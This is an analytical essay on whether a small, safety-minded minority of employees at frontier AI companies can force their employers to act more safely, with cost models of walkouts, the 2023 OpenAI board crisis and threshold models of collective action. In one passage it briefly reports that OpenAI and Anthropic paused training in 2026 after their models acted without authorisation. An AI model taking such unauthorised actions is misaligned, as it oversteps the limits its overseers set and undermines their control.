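# Whether a small minority of employees can change what AI companies do

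## The claim and what it assumes

Employee activism at AI companies means staff trying to change what their employer builds, sells or releases, rather than what it pays them. Staff have signed open letters, gone to regulators and the press, resigned in public and, more recently, begun to form unions. Most attention goes to frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable models. The chief executives of all three signed a statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and their companies have continued to build more capable models since.

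Some writers have concluded that employees are the most promising check on AI companies. The strong form of their claim is that a small, committed group, up to about a tenth of the staff, could force a frontier AI company to act more safely with the support of public opinion and effective altruists.

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that grew up around a group of Oxford philosophers in the late 2000s. Its members try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. They focused mainly on global poverty at first, and many later turned to AI safety. That field now draws a large share of its funding and recruits from the movement. EA money has also gone to AI companies. Open Philanthropy, then the movement's largest funder, granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

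### Who makes the argument

The psychiatrist and essayist Scott Alexander argued for organising in *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in November 2026. The usual objection is that a rival will build whatever one company's staff refuse to build. According to Steinhorn (2026), in *Can “Superintelligence” Researcher Unions Decentralize AI Power?*, Alexander replies that if unions at enough AI companies boycotted work together, the threat of a competitor stepping in would matter less. Unions at several companies would be much bigger than a group of a few dozen people at one, so even if the unions could win, it wouldn't follow that the smaller group could.

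Employees who form a union are also choosing to stay. In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman described two responses to an organisation that is going wrong. People can leave (exit) or object from within (voice). A complaint has more force when the person making it could plausibly leave. But when leaving is easy, an organisation loses its critics, because the people who care most tend to go first. The deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio (2026) argued for exit in *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*. Scott Alexander had opposed a general call for safety-minded staff to quit, a position that Mowshowitz (2026) disputes in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. *what if ai safety employees unionised*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, points out that resigning removes all of a person's bargaining power with the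 old employer.

The claim that a few employees can change what AI companies do comes from *Researchers United?*, a commentary that a venture capitalist wrote for Brookings, a Washington think tank, in early 2025. It argues that power over AI may rest more with the people who build it than with chief executives, because their skills are scarce and in demand. An accomplished technologist had once told the author that maybe 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. That number had grown, but few people could advance the state of the art, the doctorates behind such work take years, and standout researchers earned $5 million a year or more. Since making anything new requires many people, the commentary argues, "all it takes is a small number of committed employees to influence development".

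That last step is weaker than the rest. When work needs many people, a small group has power over it only if the remaining employees can't do the group's share. If they can, a large workforce is a reason to expect the work to continue.

Brookings also concedes that no employee may be able to stop the release of a risky model single-handedly. Training a model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and leaders control those budgets. It also acknowledges that some people have resigned after finding they could not change their company's direction, and that others take their places, often with similar ideas. The changes it presents as realistic are mostly gradual: staff can shape how the company evaluates models and which research gets resources, influence hiring, and press for a board seat or a works council (a formal staff body that advises management).

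The most dramatic case in the commentary is a poor test of the claim about minorities. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees, over nine-tenths of the company, threatened to leave, and he was back within a week. They risked little by threatening to leave, because Microsoft had offered them jobs, and they wanted a change in who ran the company. The episode is good evidence that an AI company can't survive losing nearly everyone, but it is little evidence of what would happen if fifty people left over a safety demand.

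In *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* (May 2026), the journalist Garrison Lovely also regards frontier researchers as irreplaceable for now. He thinks they can strongly influence whether a company takes on a particular piece of Pentagon work, but he does not expect them to turn their employers away from what he believes those employers want most, which is AI that makes human workers obsolete.

*Unions for AI safety?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes outside backing for employees. The AI safety community would start or support a union of AI workers, who could then slow their work or strike at several companies at once.

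### Who would have to give way

A demand has to reach someone with the power to grant it, and that person sits in a different place at each company.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Since a restructuring in October 2025, its business has been a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. A nonprofit foundation appoints the directors. At the time of the restructuring, the foundation owned about 26% of the company and Microsoft about 27%. Altman runs the company day to day. In principle, staff who fail to persuade him can appeal to a board with a duty to the mission, but his firing and reinstatement in 2023 are likely to make any board wary of overruling him.

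Anthropic's founders control the company. Before its stock-market listing, which *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) dates to 19 November 2026, Anthropic adopted a structure that, according to Steinhorn, gives its seven founders a single voting block of 50.1%. Outside shareholders cannot outvote them, so public pressure on Anthropic has to work through customers, governments, recruits or the founders' own consciences.

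Google DeepMind has the longest chain of command. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Google belongs to Alphabet, and Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a class of shares that gives them a majority of the votes. DeepMind's chief executive never had the final say, so employees who persuade DeepMind's management still have to persuade Google. Demis Hassabis, who was chief executive for years, left the post in August 2026 amid what Nolan (2026), in *Behind the exit of DeepMind’s CEO*, describes as low morale, an exodus of talent and delayed models.

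A tenth of a workforce can be about a hundred people or many thousands, depending on its size. OpenAI and Anthropic each employed thousands of people by the end of 2025, so a tenth of either is hundreds. DeepMind's London office, where a union vote is pending, has 1,200 employees according to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), so a tenth is 120. At Google, the share depends on which employees are counted. Lovely reports that nearly 1,000 Google employees signed a letter in early 2026 against certain military uses of AI. That number would be most of the London office, but it is about half of one percent of the roughly 183,000 people Alphabet employed at the end of 2024.

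### The six premises

Taken apart, the claim rests on six premises:

1. A few staff have skills or knowledge that the company would struggle to replace.
2. Those staff can commit to act together.
3. Public attention raises the cost of refusing them.
4. Support from effective altruists lowers the personal cost of acting.
5. The company would rather concede than wait them out.
6. The concession lasts.

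These assumptions are not equally essential. Employees who were united and hard enough to replace could perhaps succeed without support from the public or effective altruists, but no amount of outside support would help employees the company didn't need.

The assumption that staff are hard to replace looks solid for top researchers and doubtful for everyone else. Interviewed in *How Can Tech Workers Defeat the Oligarchy?* (Blanc, 2026), the writer and organiser JS Tan says that tech workers had a lot of individual bargaining power when employers were competing for them, but that this changed in 2022, when interest rates rose and companies took a harder line with staff. He lists AI ethics teams among the targets of the layoffs that followed. Tan is describing the industry as a whole, and $5 million pay packages suggest that frontier researchers have escaped the trend. But the employees most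 willing to act over safety are often safety staff, who work to reduce the risks from AI models. A company needs its capabilities staff, who make the models more powerful, to release the next model on time. A group made up only of safety staff could therefore be hard to replace and still cause little delay by leaving.

The scarcity may not last, either. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that some researchers think their expertise will command a premium for only a limited time, because AI systems may do more of the work of developing new models. Lovely similarly argues that companies that fully automate AI research could replace their most expensive workers with chips, though he expected this to happen after 2026. By November, Mowshowitz thought that superintelligent AI researchers might or might not arrive within a year.

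Staff have to want the same thing before they can commit together, and writers on this subject often assume that they do. Someone replying to another forum post, *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?*, objects that workers may not care as much about safety as management does. A source told Axios that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has worried that new recruits are coming for the money rather than the mission. Employees who do care about safety have a strong reason to keep quiet if they hold unvested stock (shares they forfeit by leaving too early). Such stock also limits what effective altruists can do to help. Replacing one year's pay for fifty researchers on $5 million each would cost $250 million, so outside support would more plausibly go to less well-paid staff, or to cheaper things such as legal help.

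DeepMind's history supports the doubts about whether a concession would last. When the founders sold the company to Google in 2014, they obtained clauses that barred military use of DeepMind's technology and promised an independent ethics board to govern any artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. Lovely recounts that the board met only once, in 2015. The founders tried to break away in 2017 but stayed after Google raised their pay and their staff's. In early 2025 Google removed a section of its AI policy that had ruled out applications likely to cause harm. The founders had far more bargaining power in 2014 than any group of employees is likely to have, and Google's promises to them were in a contract.

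A company can also gradually weaken employee pressure through hiring. A comment on *Unions for AI safety?* warns that if employers come to see safety-minded people as wanting to slow the company down, hiring teams will start to filter them out. Even if staff won a demand, there could be nobody left at the company to defend it a few years later.

### When a company concedes

A company's leaders will concede rather than wait when refusing would harm the company more than conceding. Refusing can cause delays, drive employees to leave, make hiring harder, damage the company's reputation and create political trouble. Conceding means giving up revenue, losing speed against rivals, and setting a precedent that invites further demands. Employees have leverage when they can make refusing the more harmful choice. Lovely describes this as the ability to "make capitulation cost more than resistance",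 where capitulation means a company's surrender to the Pentagon.

Time enters on the refusing side. Let *r* be what a stoppage costs the company per week, *T* the number of weeks the leaders expect the staff to hold out, and *F* the one-off damage from bad publicity and resignations. With *C* for the cost of conceding, the company gives way if

*F* + *rT* > *C*.

As an invented example, suppose a stoppage costs $20 million a week, leaders expect it to last five weeks, and publicity does another $30 million of harm. Refusing the employees' demand then costs $130 million, so the company should drop a contract worth $100 million but keep one worth $200 million. Scarce skills raise the weekly cost *r*, public attention raises the publicity harm *F*, and a fund that can visibly support strikers for months raises the expected length *T*. The fund may not have to pay out much, because *T* depends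 on how long the leaders believe the staff can last.

The inequality also helps explain Lovely's distinction between contracts and the main goal. A single contract is a small part of a frontier company's business, so *C* is modest. Slowing the training of the next model while rivals carry on puts the whole business at risk, and a few dozen people may be unable to impose a loss that large. Alexander's boycott across companies lowers *C*, because each company loses less by stopping if its rivals have to stop too.

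It also suggests why concessions don't last. Once staff go back to work and newspapers stop covering the dispute, *r* and *F* fall towards zero, but the company keeps paying for what it conceded. Leaders then have a strong reason to reverse the decision quietly, unless the staff have won something hard to undo, such as a law or a contract that someone outside the company can enforce.

### Influential and decisive

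Staff pressure is influential if it affects a decision in any way, for example by changing the timing or wording, or by adding to several other reasons. It is decisive only if the company took a step that its leaders had resisted and would not have taken it without the pressure. This second test is much stricter because it requires judging what would have happened otherwise, and companies rarely admit that they were forced. The best evidence usually dates from the time of the decision, before anyone could revise their account of it. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on internal Slack messages, which can show what a leader wanted before colleagues objected.

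A concession does not count as evidence of employee influence if the company's leaders already wanted it. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models without guarantees against domestic mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons, and the US government responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk. Around that time, employees at Google and OpenAI were signing a letter against the same uses. Anthropic's refusal was costly and was what the signatories hoped for, but its CEO, Dario Amodei, had argued for it himself, so any staff who urged him to refuse would have been agreeing with him.

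Hassabis's departure is not a case of decisive pressure either, but for a different reason. Unhappy staff may well have hastened it, but low morale is not a demand, and a change of chief executive does not by itself make a company more careful. Pressure counts as decisive only if it comes with a request specific enough for outsiders to check whether the company granted it and kept its word a year or two later.

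## What it costs a company when staff stop work

When staff at an AI company stop work, they mainly set back the next model. Customers can keep using and paying for the current one while the people who trained it are on strike. A stoppage therefore does damage more slowly than a rail strike, which stops the trains the same day. The engineers who keep the service running could cut off revenue at once, but an outage would also hurt customers who have no part in the dispute.

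So the power of a small group depends on how long the next model slips without them.

### Why a few people are hard to replace

A company makes a new model by running thousands of chips together for weeks or months. Its researchers first decide how large the model should be, what mix of data to train it on and which techniques to use. They call this a recipe, and they write down only part of it. The rest is their memory of which experiments failed and how somebody rescued a run that was going wrong. According to 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a report on hiring at Chinese AI companies, when a key researcher leaves for a competitor, the company loses an employee and the competitor gains this knowledge. One recruiter in the report thinks that only 200 people in China could lead a large training run. That is a guess, as was the figure of 100 people worldwide that the Brookings author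 had once heard, but the two are of the same order of magnitude.

Mistakes in training AI models are expensive. The Chinese commentator 宁 (2026) estimates in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* that a training run that crashes and has to restart can cost tens of millions of yuan in a few days, and sometimes more than 100 million (about $14 million).

Hiring someone who can prevent such mistakes may take a long time. ByteDance's founder spent eight months persuading Wu Yonghui to lead the company's AI work. Hiring can also be very quick. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines, announced on 27 July 2026 that she was leaving, and 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026) says there were reports by 29 July that she had joined OpenAI, though the talks may well have started earlier. Neither case shows how long a company would need to replace forty people at once, and the new arrivals would have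 to learn its systems from colleagues who were already behind. The software engineer Fred Brooks wrote in 1975 that adding people to a late project makes it later.

### Belfield's argument and the market since

*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) is the fullest early account of AI workers' power. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, wrote it after two years of protests at Google and other technology companies. He took his definition of bargaining power from labour economics: the ability to impose losses on the other side if there is no agreement, while avoiding or absorbing your own. The paper opens with a 2019 remark by Demis Hassabis, who then ran DeepMind. Hassabis advised AI researchers to vote with their feet and said that "researchers individually have a lot of power", because they were in short supply.

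Belfield went through five conditions that help workers win a dispute and thought that AI workers met four of them:

- Their employers' products needed constant upkeep, and consumer companies feared bad publicity.
- The work depended on highly skilled people, so a company could not carry on with a skeleton crew.
- Employers wanted more specialists than they could find.
- Staff seemed willing to act. In a small British survey, 16% of people working in AI had left a company over a product they thought might harm society, against 5% of all tech workers.

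Tech workers fell short on one condition, the structure of bargaining. Few belonged to a union, and non-disclosure agreements kept many of them quiet even after they had left their jobs.

Belfield thought this might not last. Estimates of the world's AI talent ranged from about 22,000 people to 300,000, and more students were starting degrees in the field. Companies might also move from research to more routine work that less skilled people could do. But he thought demand for talent might grow as fast as supply.

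Pay grew faster at the top of the market. The going rate in Belfield's paper was $300,000 to $500,000 a year for specialists with little or no industry experience. *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) puts Anthropic's staff costs at $107,000 per worker per month, or almost $1.3 million a year, averaged across all its staff. OpenAI's British arm had 110 staff in 2025, who cost an average of about £2.3 million each (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that a few elite researchers have packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. It also reports that some get favourable vesting terms, which should make it easier for them to leave. An OpenAI investor told Axios that AI chief executives have to prioritise safety and embrace regulation if they want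 to keep their best researchers.

High pay overstates the power of someone who wants to quit over safety. 宁 argues that companies set top salaries by asking how much they would lose if a rival hired the person. Part of that loss is the rival's gain, so a researcher who resigns in protest and then goes to a university, or takes a year off, does only part of the damage that the company was paying to prevent. 宁 also thinks that companies pay this premium for work on whatever is currently the narrowest bottleneck in AI development, so the same person with the same skills is worth less when the bottleneck moves.

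AI companies also often lose scarce people and carry on. Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785, according to 宁. About 50 researchers and engineers moved from OpenAI to Anthropic and Meta in a year, according to 钟 (2026) in *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界，AI 人才战打到具身智能*. When Meta took eight OpenAI researchers within two weeks, a memo from OpenAI's chief research officer compared it to a burglary, yet OpenAI kept releasing stronger models. But 50 people in a year is about one a week, which leaves time to hand over work and hire others. A company that lost forty people in one morning would not have that time.

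Anthropic's researchers have been there for a median of only 0.8 years, mostly because the research staff grew by about 150%. Many of the people who now run Anthropic's research therefore learned its systems within months, which is a reason to doubt that departures would set a company back for very long.

DeepMind may be a counterexample. Within three days in June 2026, the Nobel laureate John Jumper left for Anthropic and Noam Shazeer, who co-invented the architecture behind modern language models, left for OpenAI. DeepMind's models were running late by the time Hassabis stepped down in August. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the departures caused the delays or people left because things were already going badly.

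### Forty people out of 4,000

Suppose that 40 people leave a company of 4,000 on the same day. They are 1% of the staff. The delay they cause depends heavily on where they worked, and a rough calculation shows how heavily. It rests on these assumptions:

- The company earns $500 million a week. This follows from Anthropic's revenue of $6.6 million per employee, a figure in Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, applied to 4,000 people.
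- Its next model is 26 weeks from release and will raise revenue by a fifth, or $100 million a week.
- A team of 400 runs the training, and its speed is proportional to its size.
- The company finds no replacements before the release.
- If 40 of the 400 leave together, the others need five extra weeks to learn systems that only the leavers understood.
- The company never recovers a quarter of the revenue it misses during the delay.

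If 1% of the training team is missing, 26 weeks of work takes about 26.3 weeks (26 ÷ 0.99). If 10% is missing, it takes about 28.9 weeks (26 ÷ 0.9), plus the five weeks of relearning.

| | 40 leavers spread evenly | 40 leavers from the training team |
|---|---|---|
| Training staff lost | 4 of 400 | 40 of 400 |
| Delay from missing hands | 2 days | 2.9 weeks |
| Delay from missing knowledge | none | 5 weeks |
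| Total delay | 2 days | 7.9 weeks |
| Revenue missed during the delay | $26 million | $790 million |
| Revenue lost for good | $7 million | $200 million |

The same number of people cause thirty times the delay when they all come from the team that runs training. The least certain assumption is that colleagues would need five weeks to learn the systems. If they could take over immediately, the permanent loss would fall to about $70 million, and if they needed three months it would rise to about $400 million. The assumption about speed probably overstates the effect of people leaving, because when a shortage of chips limits how many experiments a team can run, losing a tenth of the people slows the work by less than a tenth.

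The estimate counts only a quarter of the missed revenue as lost because customers can often delay a purchase rather than cancel it. A bank that planned to rebuild its customer service around the new model in March can do it in May instead, and it will still pay for the project. At an interest rate of 10% a year, waiting eight weeks for a payment costs the seller about 1.5% of it. The seller loses the whole payment only if the customer moves to a rival and stays there, or if the customer would have used the model in those weeks and doesn't make up for it later. AI companies are more exposed to such losses than companies with long contracts because, as Fried notes, many of Anthropic's customers pay by usage and make no multiyear commitment. A quarter may be too low, and using a half instead would double the last row of the table.

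Some evidence suggests that not all customers leave when a company falls behind for a few months. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Anthropic's models went through a rough patch relative to its rivals'. Its revenue still grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which he regards as disappointing.

Idle chips could cost more than lost sales. Anthropic has $637 billion of computing commitments, according to Fried, including minimum payments it owes even if it doesn't use the capacity. It expects its payments to SpaceX alone to reach $3.1 billion a month. If a stoppage left a tenth of the SpaceX capacity idle, the company would waste about $70 million a week, nearly three times the weekly permanent loss in the example. But a company short of chips would probably find another use for them, such as serving customers or running other experiments.

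A loss of $200 million is less than three days' revenue for this company, but to avoid it the company should still prefer to spend $50 million on extra safety testing or give up a contract that earns it $100 million. If the staff want it to hold the model back for 13 weeks, that would cost $325 million on the same assumptions, so refusing is cheaper unless bad publicity does about another $125 million of harm. The share of revenue lost for good makes no difference to this comparison. If a week of delay costs the same whoever causes it, a walkout that delays a model by eight weeks can't by itself make a company accept a safety delay of more than eight weeks.

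Leaders can also try to buy the group off. Paying each of the 40 an extra $5 million would cost $200 million, the same as letting them go. Google's pay rises kept DeepMind's founders from breaking away in 2017. Anthropic could afford to pay more, since it spent $3.2 billion on personnel in the first half of 2026 and had revenue of $16.3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). But people who object on principle may refuse the money. They might also try to enlarge their group, for instance through conditional pledges, which bind only once enough colleagues have made the same promise.

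Staff can stop important work without resigning. Lovely reports that members of the DeepMind union have considered "research strikes", in which they would avoid any work likely to improve core products such as Gemini significantly, but carry on with minor updates so that managers wouldn't notice. The strikers would keep their pay and unvested stock, and Google couldn't easily replace people it couldn't identify. But leaders who don't notice a strike have no reason to concede, so the union would have to announce it while members hid their own participation. Google could then reasonably doubt how many people had joined.

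### OpenAI, November 2023

The clearest success of a threat to quit came at OpenAI, where nearly everyone took part. On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of the six directors made the decision: Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; and Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who both had ties to effective altruism. All but Sutskever were from outside the company. The board also removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as board chairman. He resigned from the company that day, and three senior researchers resigned that night.

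The directors gave staff and investors almost no explanation. Over the weekend both groups pressed for Altman's return, and the board negotiated with him, but the talks broke down. On Sunday night the board appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Within hours Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, said it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research group.

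On Monday morning about 500 employees published a letter saying that they might leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated both men and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone at OpenAI. A senior Microsoft executive said publicly that the company would match their pay. The number of signatures soon passed 700. Sutskever signed too, although he had voted for the dismissal three days earlier, and said he regretted it. Many of the signatories were new to the company. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reports that OpenAI had grown from 375 employees in February to 770, so more than half of the staff had joined since then, under the dismissed chief executive.

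Many of them also had money at stake, because Altman's dismissal had put a planned share sale in doubt. Employees were about to sell some of their shares to investors led by the venture firm Thrive Capital, in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value at the start of the year. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and was joined by two new directors. The share sale later went ahead.

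Fortune (2025) attributes the reversal to pressure from employees and investors, and the two are difficult to separate. The staff were probably decisive, since the board resisted investors for a weekend and appointed a new chief executive at the end of it, then gave way the day after the letter. But the staff had this influence only because Microsoft's offer made their threat believable. Some employees later told reporters that they had not really wanted to work for Microsoft, but the directors could not have known that, and if the staff had left, the board would have had little left to govern. The change has also lasted, as Altman still runs the company three years later.

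A safety-minded minority would have neither the numbers nor the guaranteed jobs that OpenAI's employees had. Those employees were also fighting a board that many outsiders saw as the cautious side. The dispute was not clearly about safety, and Shear said the board had not removed Altman over any specific safety disagreement. But OpenAI's founders had set up the nonprofit board so it could put the mission ahead of profit, and three of the four directors who tried to overrule the chief executive lost their seats. The episode also did lasting harm to effective altruism's reputation.

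### Staff who would fight a slowdown

Capabilities staff could make the same threat to oppose a pause in training, and in some ways theirs would be stronger. Suppose a company's leaders decide, perhaps under pressure from safety staff, to stop training more powerful models for a year. The people who train those models would lose the work they came to do. Much of their pay is in shares whose value depends on the company's growth. A rival would gladly hire them, and unlike someone who resigns over safety, they would have no qualms about joining it.

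Their departure would leave the company less able to restart when the pause ended. If 100 of the 400 people in the earlier example left in protest, 26 weeks of work would take almost 35 once training resumed, even if nobody had to relearn anything. Rivals that hired them would also speed up, so the pause might do little for safety overall. Leaders who expect this have a strong incentive never to pause. In the inequality *F* + *rT* > *C*, the threat of their departure raises *C*, the cost of conceding, so a small group that demands a slowdown has to outweigh that threat as well as the lost revenue.

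Nobody knows how many capabilities staff would stop work. Even employees who worry about the pace of development may object to a pause. Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy, had talked to many signatories of a July 2026 statement asking for tools to slow AI development if necessary. His impression was that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

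Companies could reduce the resistance by warning staff early that a pause might come and giving each person a second role, a safety project to join if training stopped. These roles would be hard to plan in detail because the work needed would depend on what had caused the pause. But most employees would notice little change. People who keep servers running or clean data do much the same job whatever the model is for, and software companies often move staff between teams. The relatively few researchers would be harder to reassign, though this would be easier at a company where safety is already a large part of the research.

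A company could also offer capabilities researchers several years of paid leave. For the 400 people in the example, a year would cost about $510 million at Anthropic's average staff cost, or $2 billion if each earned $5 million. Fried reports that Anthropic had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, so even two years at the higher rate would use about 3% of it. But pay wouldn't keep everyone, because some researchers care more about the work than the money, and California law voids most agreements that forbid an employee to join a competitor.

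Another remedy is to pay staff mainly in cash, which would keep its value during a pause, or to buy back the shares they already own. This would remove much of their financial reason to object. It would also make it easier for anyone to leave, including safety staff who now stay for their unvested stock, so a company might hesitate.

Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed the company to managing its finances so that it could support a pause in training. But in Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, the company now will not slow down on its own and wants any slowdown to apply to the whole industry. An industry-wide pause would at least weaken capabilities staff's threat to leave, because they would have no rival to join.

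OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training in 2026 while they investigated incidents in which their models acted without authorisation, according to Fortune (2026). So leaders can stop some work when they see a specific reason. These pauses are only a mild test of how capabilities staff would react to a long pause, because both companies were reportedly still working on more powerful models.

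### Whether AI could do the strikers' work

This power depends on companies needing the people who might leave, and AI systems now do much of those people's work. Nolan reports that, according to Anthropic in June 2026, its Claude models were already writing the large majority of the code added to its codebase. OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, and the company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

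In the example, after 40 of the 400 training staff leave, the other 360 have to work 11% faster to keep to the original schedule. If the company could get that much extra work from its AI agents, it would eliminate the three-week delay caused by having fewer staff. Only help beyond what the agents were already providing before the walkout would count. The five weeks of relearning are harder to eliminate, but an agent that can read the former employees' code and experiment logs would probably shorten them. The agents would also be poorly placed to strike themselves, since the company could restore an earlier copy of any AI system that refused to work.

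AI may already have weakened the position of tech workers outside the frontier companies. Jacobin's *Tech Workers’ Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026), an interview with JS Tan, attributes much of their recent loss of power to it. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the Anthropic prospectus, the company's business plan centers on AI that improves itself, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals without it. The staff who could demand a slowdown are therefore working on the technology most likely to end their leverage.

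Even when AI writes much of the code, a few people still direct the work. OpenAI says that people set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. It also warns that research has many possible bottlenecks, so overall progress probably won't keep up with the growth in code and experiments. The share of code that AI writes is therefore a poor guide to how replaceable researchers are. A person who chooses the right experiment is still essential even if an agent writes all the code for it.

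Automation may give some individuals more power for a time. If 40 people directing agents could do what 400 do now, four of them would be a tenth of the team, and each one who left would take more of the work with them. Four people are far easier to organise than 40, but they are also far easier for a company to watch, promote or pay off. The 40 who remained would mostly be senior researchers whom the leaders had chosen themselves. Engineers who mainly write code are likely to lose their power first, possibly well before OpenAI's target date of March 2028.

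## How a few employees can get others to join

Forty people who train a company's models could delay the next model by weeks if they left on the same day. But they would first have to agree to leave, which is hard. Employees who share a worry and know they could do something about it together may still not act.

### Why people who agree do nothing

The economist Mancur Olson explained in 1965 why groups with a common interest often fail to act on it. Anyone who helps win something for a group bears the full burden of helping, but every member enjoys the result, including those who did nothing. In *Collective Action* (2008), his own summary of the theory, someone who acts alone gets a tenth of the benefit in a group of ten and a millionth in a group of a million. Everyone does better by leaving the work to others, so it may never get done. Economists call this the free-rider problem. The Stanford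 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* quotes David Hume's version from about 1740, in which a thousand neighbours can't agree to drain a meadow but two can, because each knows that the project will fail without him.

Suppose an engineer has $1 million of unvested stock and would pay $100,000 to see her company adopt a stricter testing rule. She thinks that if she is the first to demand it in public, there is a 10% chance the company will find a reason to fire her, so going first costs her $100,000 on average. Her signature might raise the rule's chances by one percentage point, which is worth $1,000 to her, so she keeps quiet. Once 200 colleagues have signed, the company can hardly fire them all. Her chance of being fired might then fall to 0.1%, which would cut her expected loss to $1,000 and make signing worth considering.

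This arithmetic assumes she counts only the rule's value to herself. Safer AI would benefit almost everyone, so an employee who cares about strangers may think a one-point improvement in the odds is worth giving up her career for. Such employees could act first when nobody else would.

Olson thought groups could overcome the problem if they were small enough, or if they could reward members who helped and punish those who didn't. Unions have used picket lines and made membership a condition of employment. Doctors' associations offer members journals, referrals and insurance. In small groups, the approval of colleagues can be enough. Olson also observed that highly skilled workers usually organise before less skilled ones, which is encouraging for AI researchers. But he expected the members who want something most to do most of the work while the rest benefit. At an AI company, capabilities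 staff who mildly favour a safety rule can leave safety staff to take the risks, even though a walkout by capabilities staff would do the company more damage.

People also hide what they think. Timur Kuran (1989) used this in *Sparks and Prairie Fires* to explain why revolutions take everyone by surprise. In his model, each person weighs the rewards and punishments for taking a side in public against the discomfort of hiding their real views. They ignore their own effect on the outcome because it is so small. While the opposition looks weak, most critics stay silent, which makes the opposition look even weaker. Then a minor event leads a few people to speak up, which makes speaking slightly safer for the next few. The CIA judged Iran to be stable 16 months before its monarchy fell in January 1979. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, told close associates in the spring of 1978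 that the Shah would survive. In *Now Out of Never*, a later paper on the East European revolutions of 1989, Kuran argues that people who hid their views had misled themselves, as well as everyone else, about their chances of success.

Employees at a quiet AI company could be hiding their discontent, as Iranians did in 1977, or they could be content. The theory doesn't help much in telling these apart beforehand, because both look the same from outside. But some employees at these companies openly voice worry about AI. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, said publicly in July 2026, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Employees can't easily see how many of their colleagues would stop work over their concerns.

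### One threshold out of a hundred

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, examines how group behavior depends on people's thresholds. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person will. If an engineer with $1 million of stock would join only after about 200 colleagues had, the engineer's threshold is about 200. Granovetter's main example was a riot, but he thought the model also applied to strikes. He expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds than teachers with it.

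Suppose 100 employees are deciding whether to walk out, and each has a threshold, which is the number of colleagues who must leave before they will. One has a threshold of 0, the next has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 walks out first, and the person with a threshold of 1 follows. Two people have now left, which is enough for the person with a threshold of 2. This continues until all 100 have left.

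If one employee's threshold changes from 1 to 2, the first employee still walks out, but nobody follows because everyone else is waiting for at least two people. Participation drops from 100 people to one, although the average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51. A reporter would probably describe the first company's employees as radicals and the second's as content except for one troublemaker, even though 99 of the 100 people are the same.

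In general, let *F*(*x*) be the number of people whose threshold is *x* or lower. If *x* people have acted so far, *F*(*x*) will have acted at the next step, and the movement stops growing when

*F*(*x*) = *x*.

In the original group *F*(1) is 2, so the walkout grows. In the changed group *F*(1) is 1, so it stops.

Such sudden jumps also occur with more realistic thresholds. Granovetter modeled 100 people whose thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25. About six people acted when the standard deviation (a measure of how widely the thresholds vary) was just under 12.2, and nearly everyone acted when it was just over that.

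A small group's success therefore depends heavily on how many people must walk out before the next employees will join. Suppose 40 people at a company of 1,000 will walk out whatever happens, and another 60 would join once 50 had walked out. The walkout stops at 40. If the organisers persuade ten of the 60 to commit in advance, the other 50 follow and 100 people walk out. The company can also use thresholds to limit a walkout. In the row of 100 employees, it could keep 98 people at work by promoting or transferring the one with a threshold of 1, if it knew who that was.

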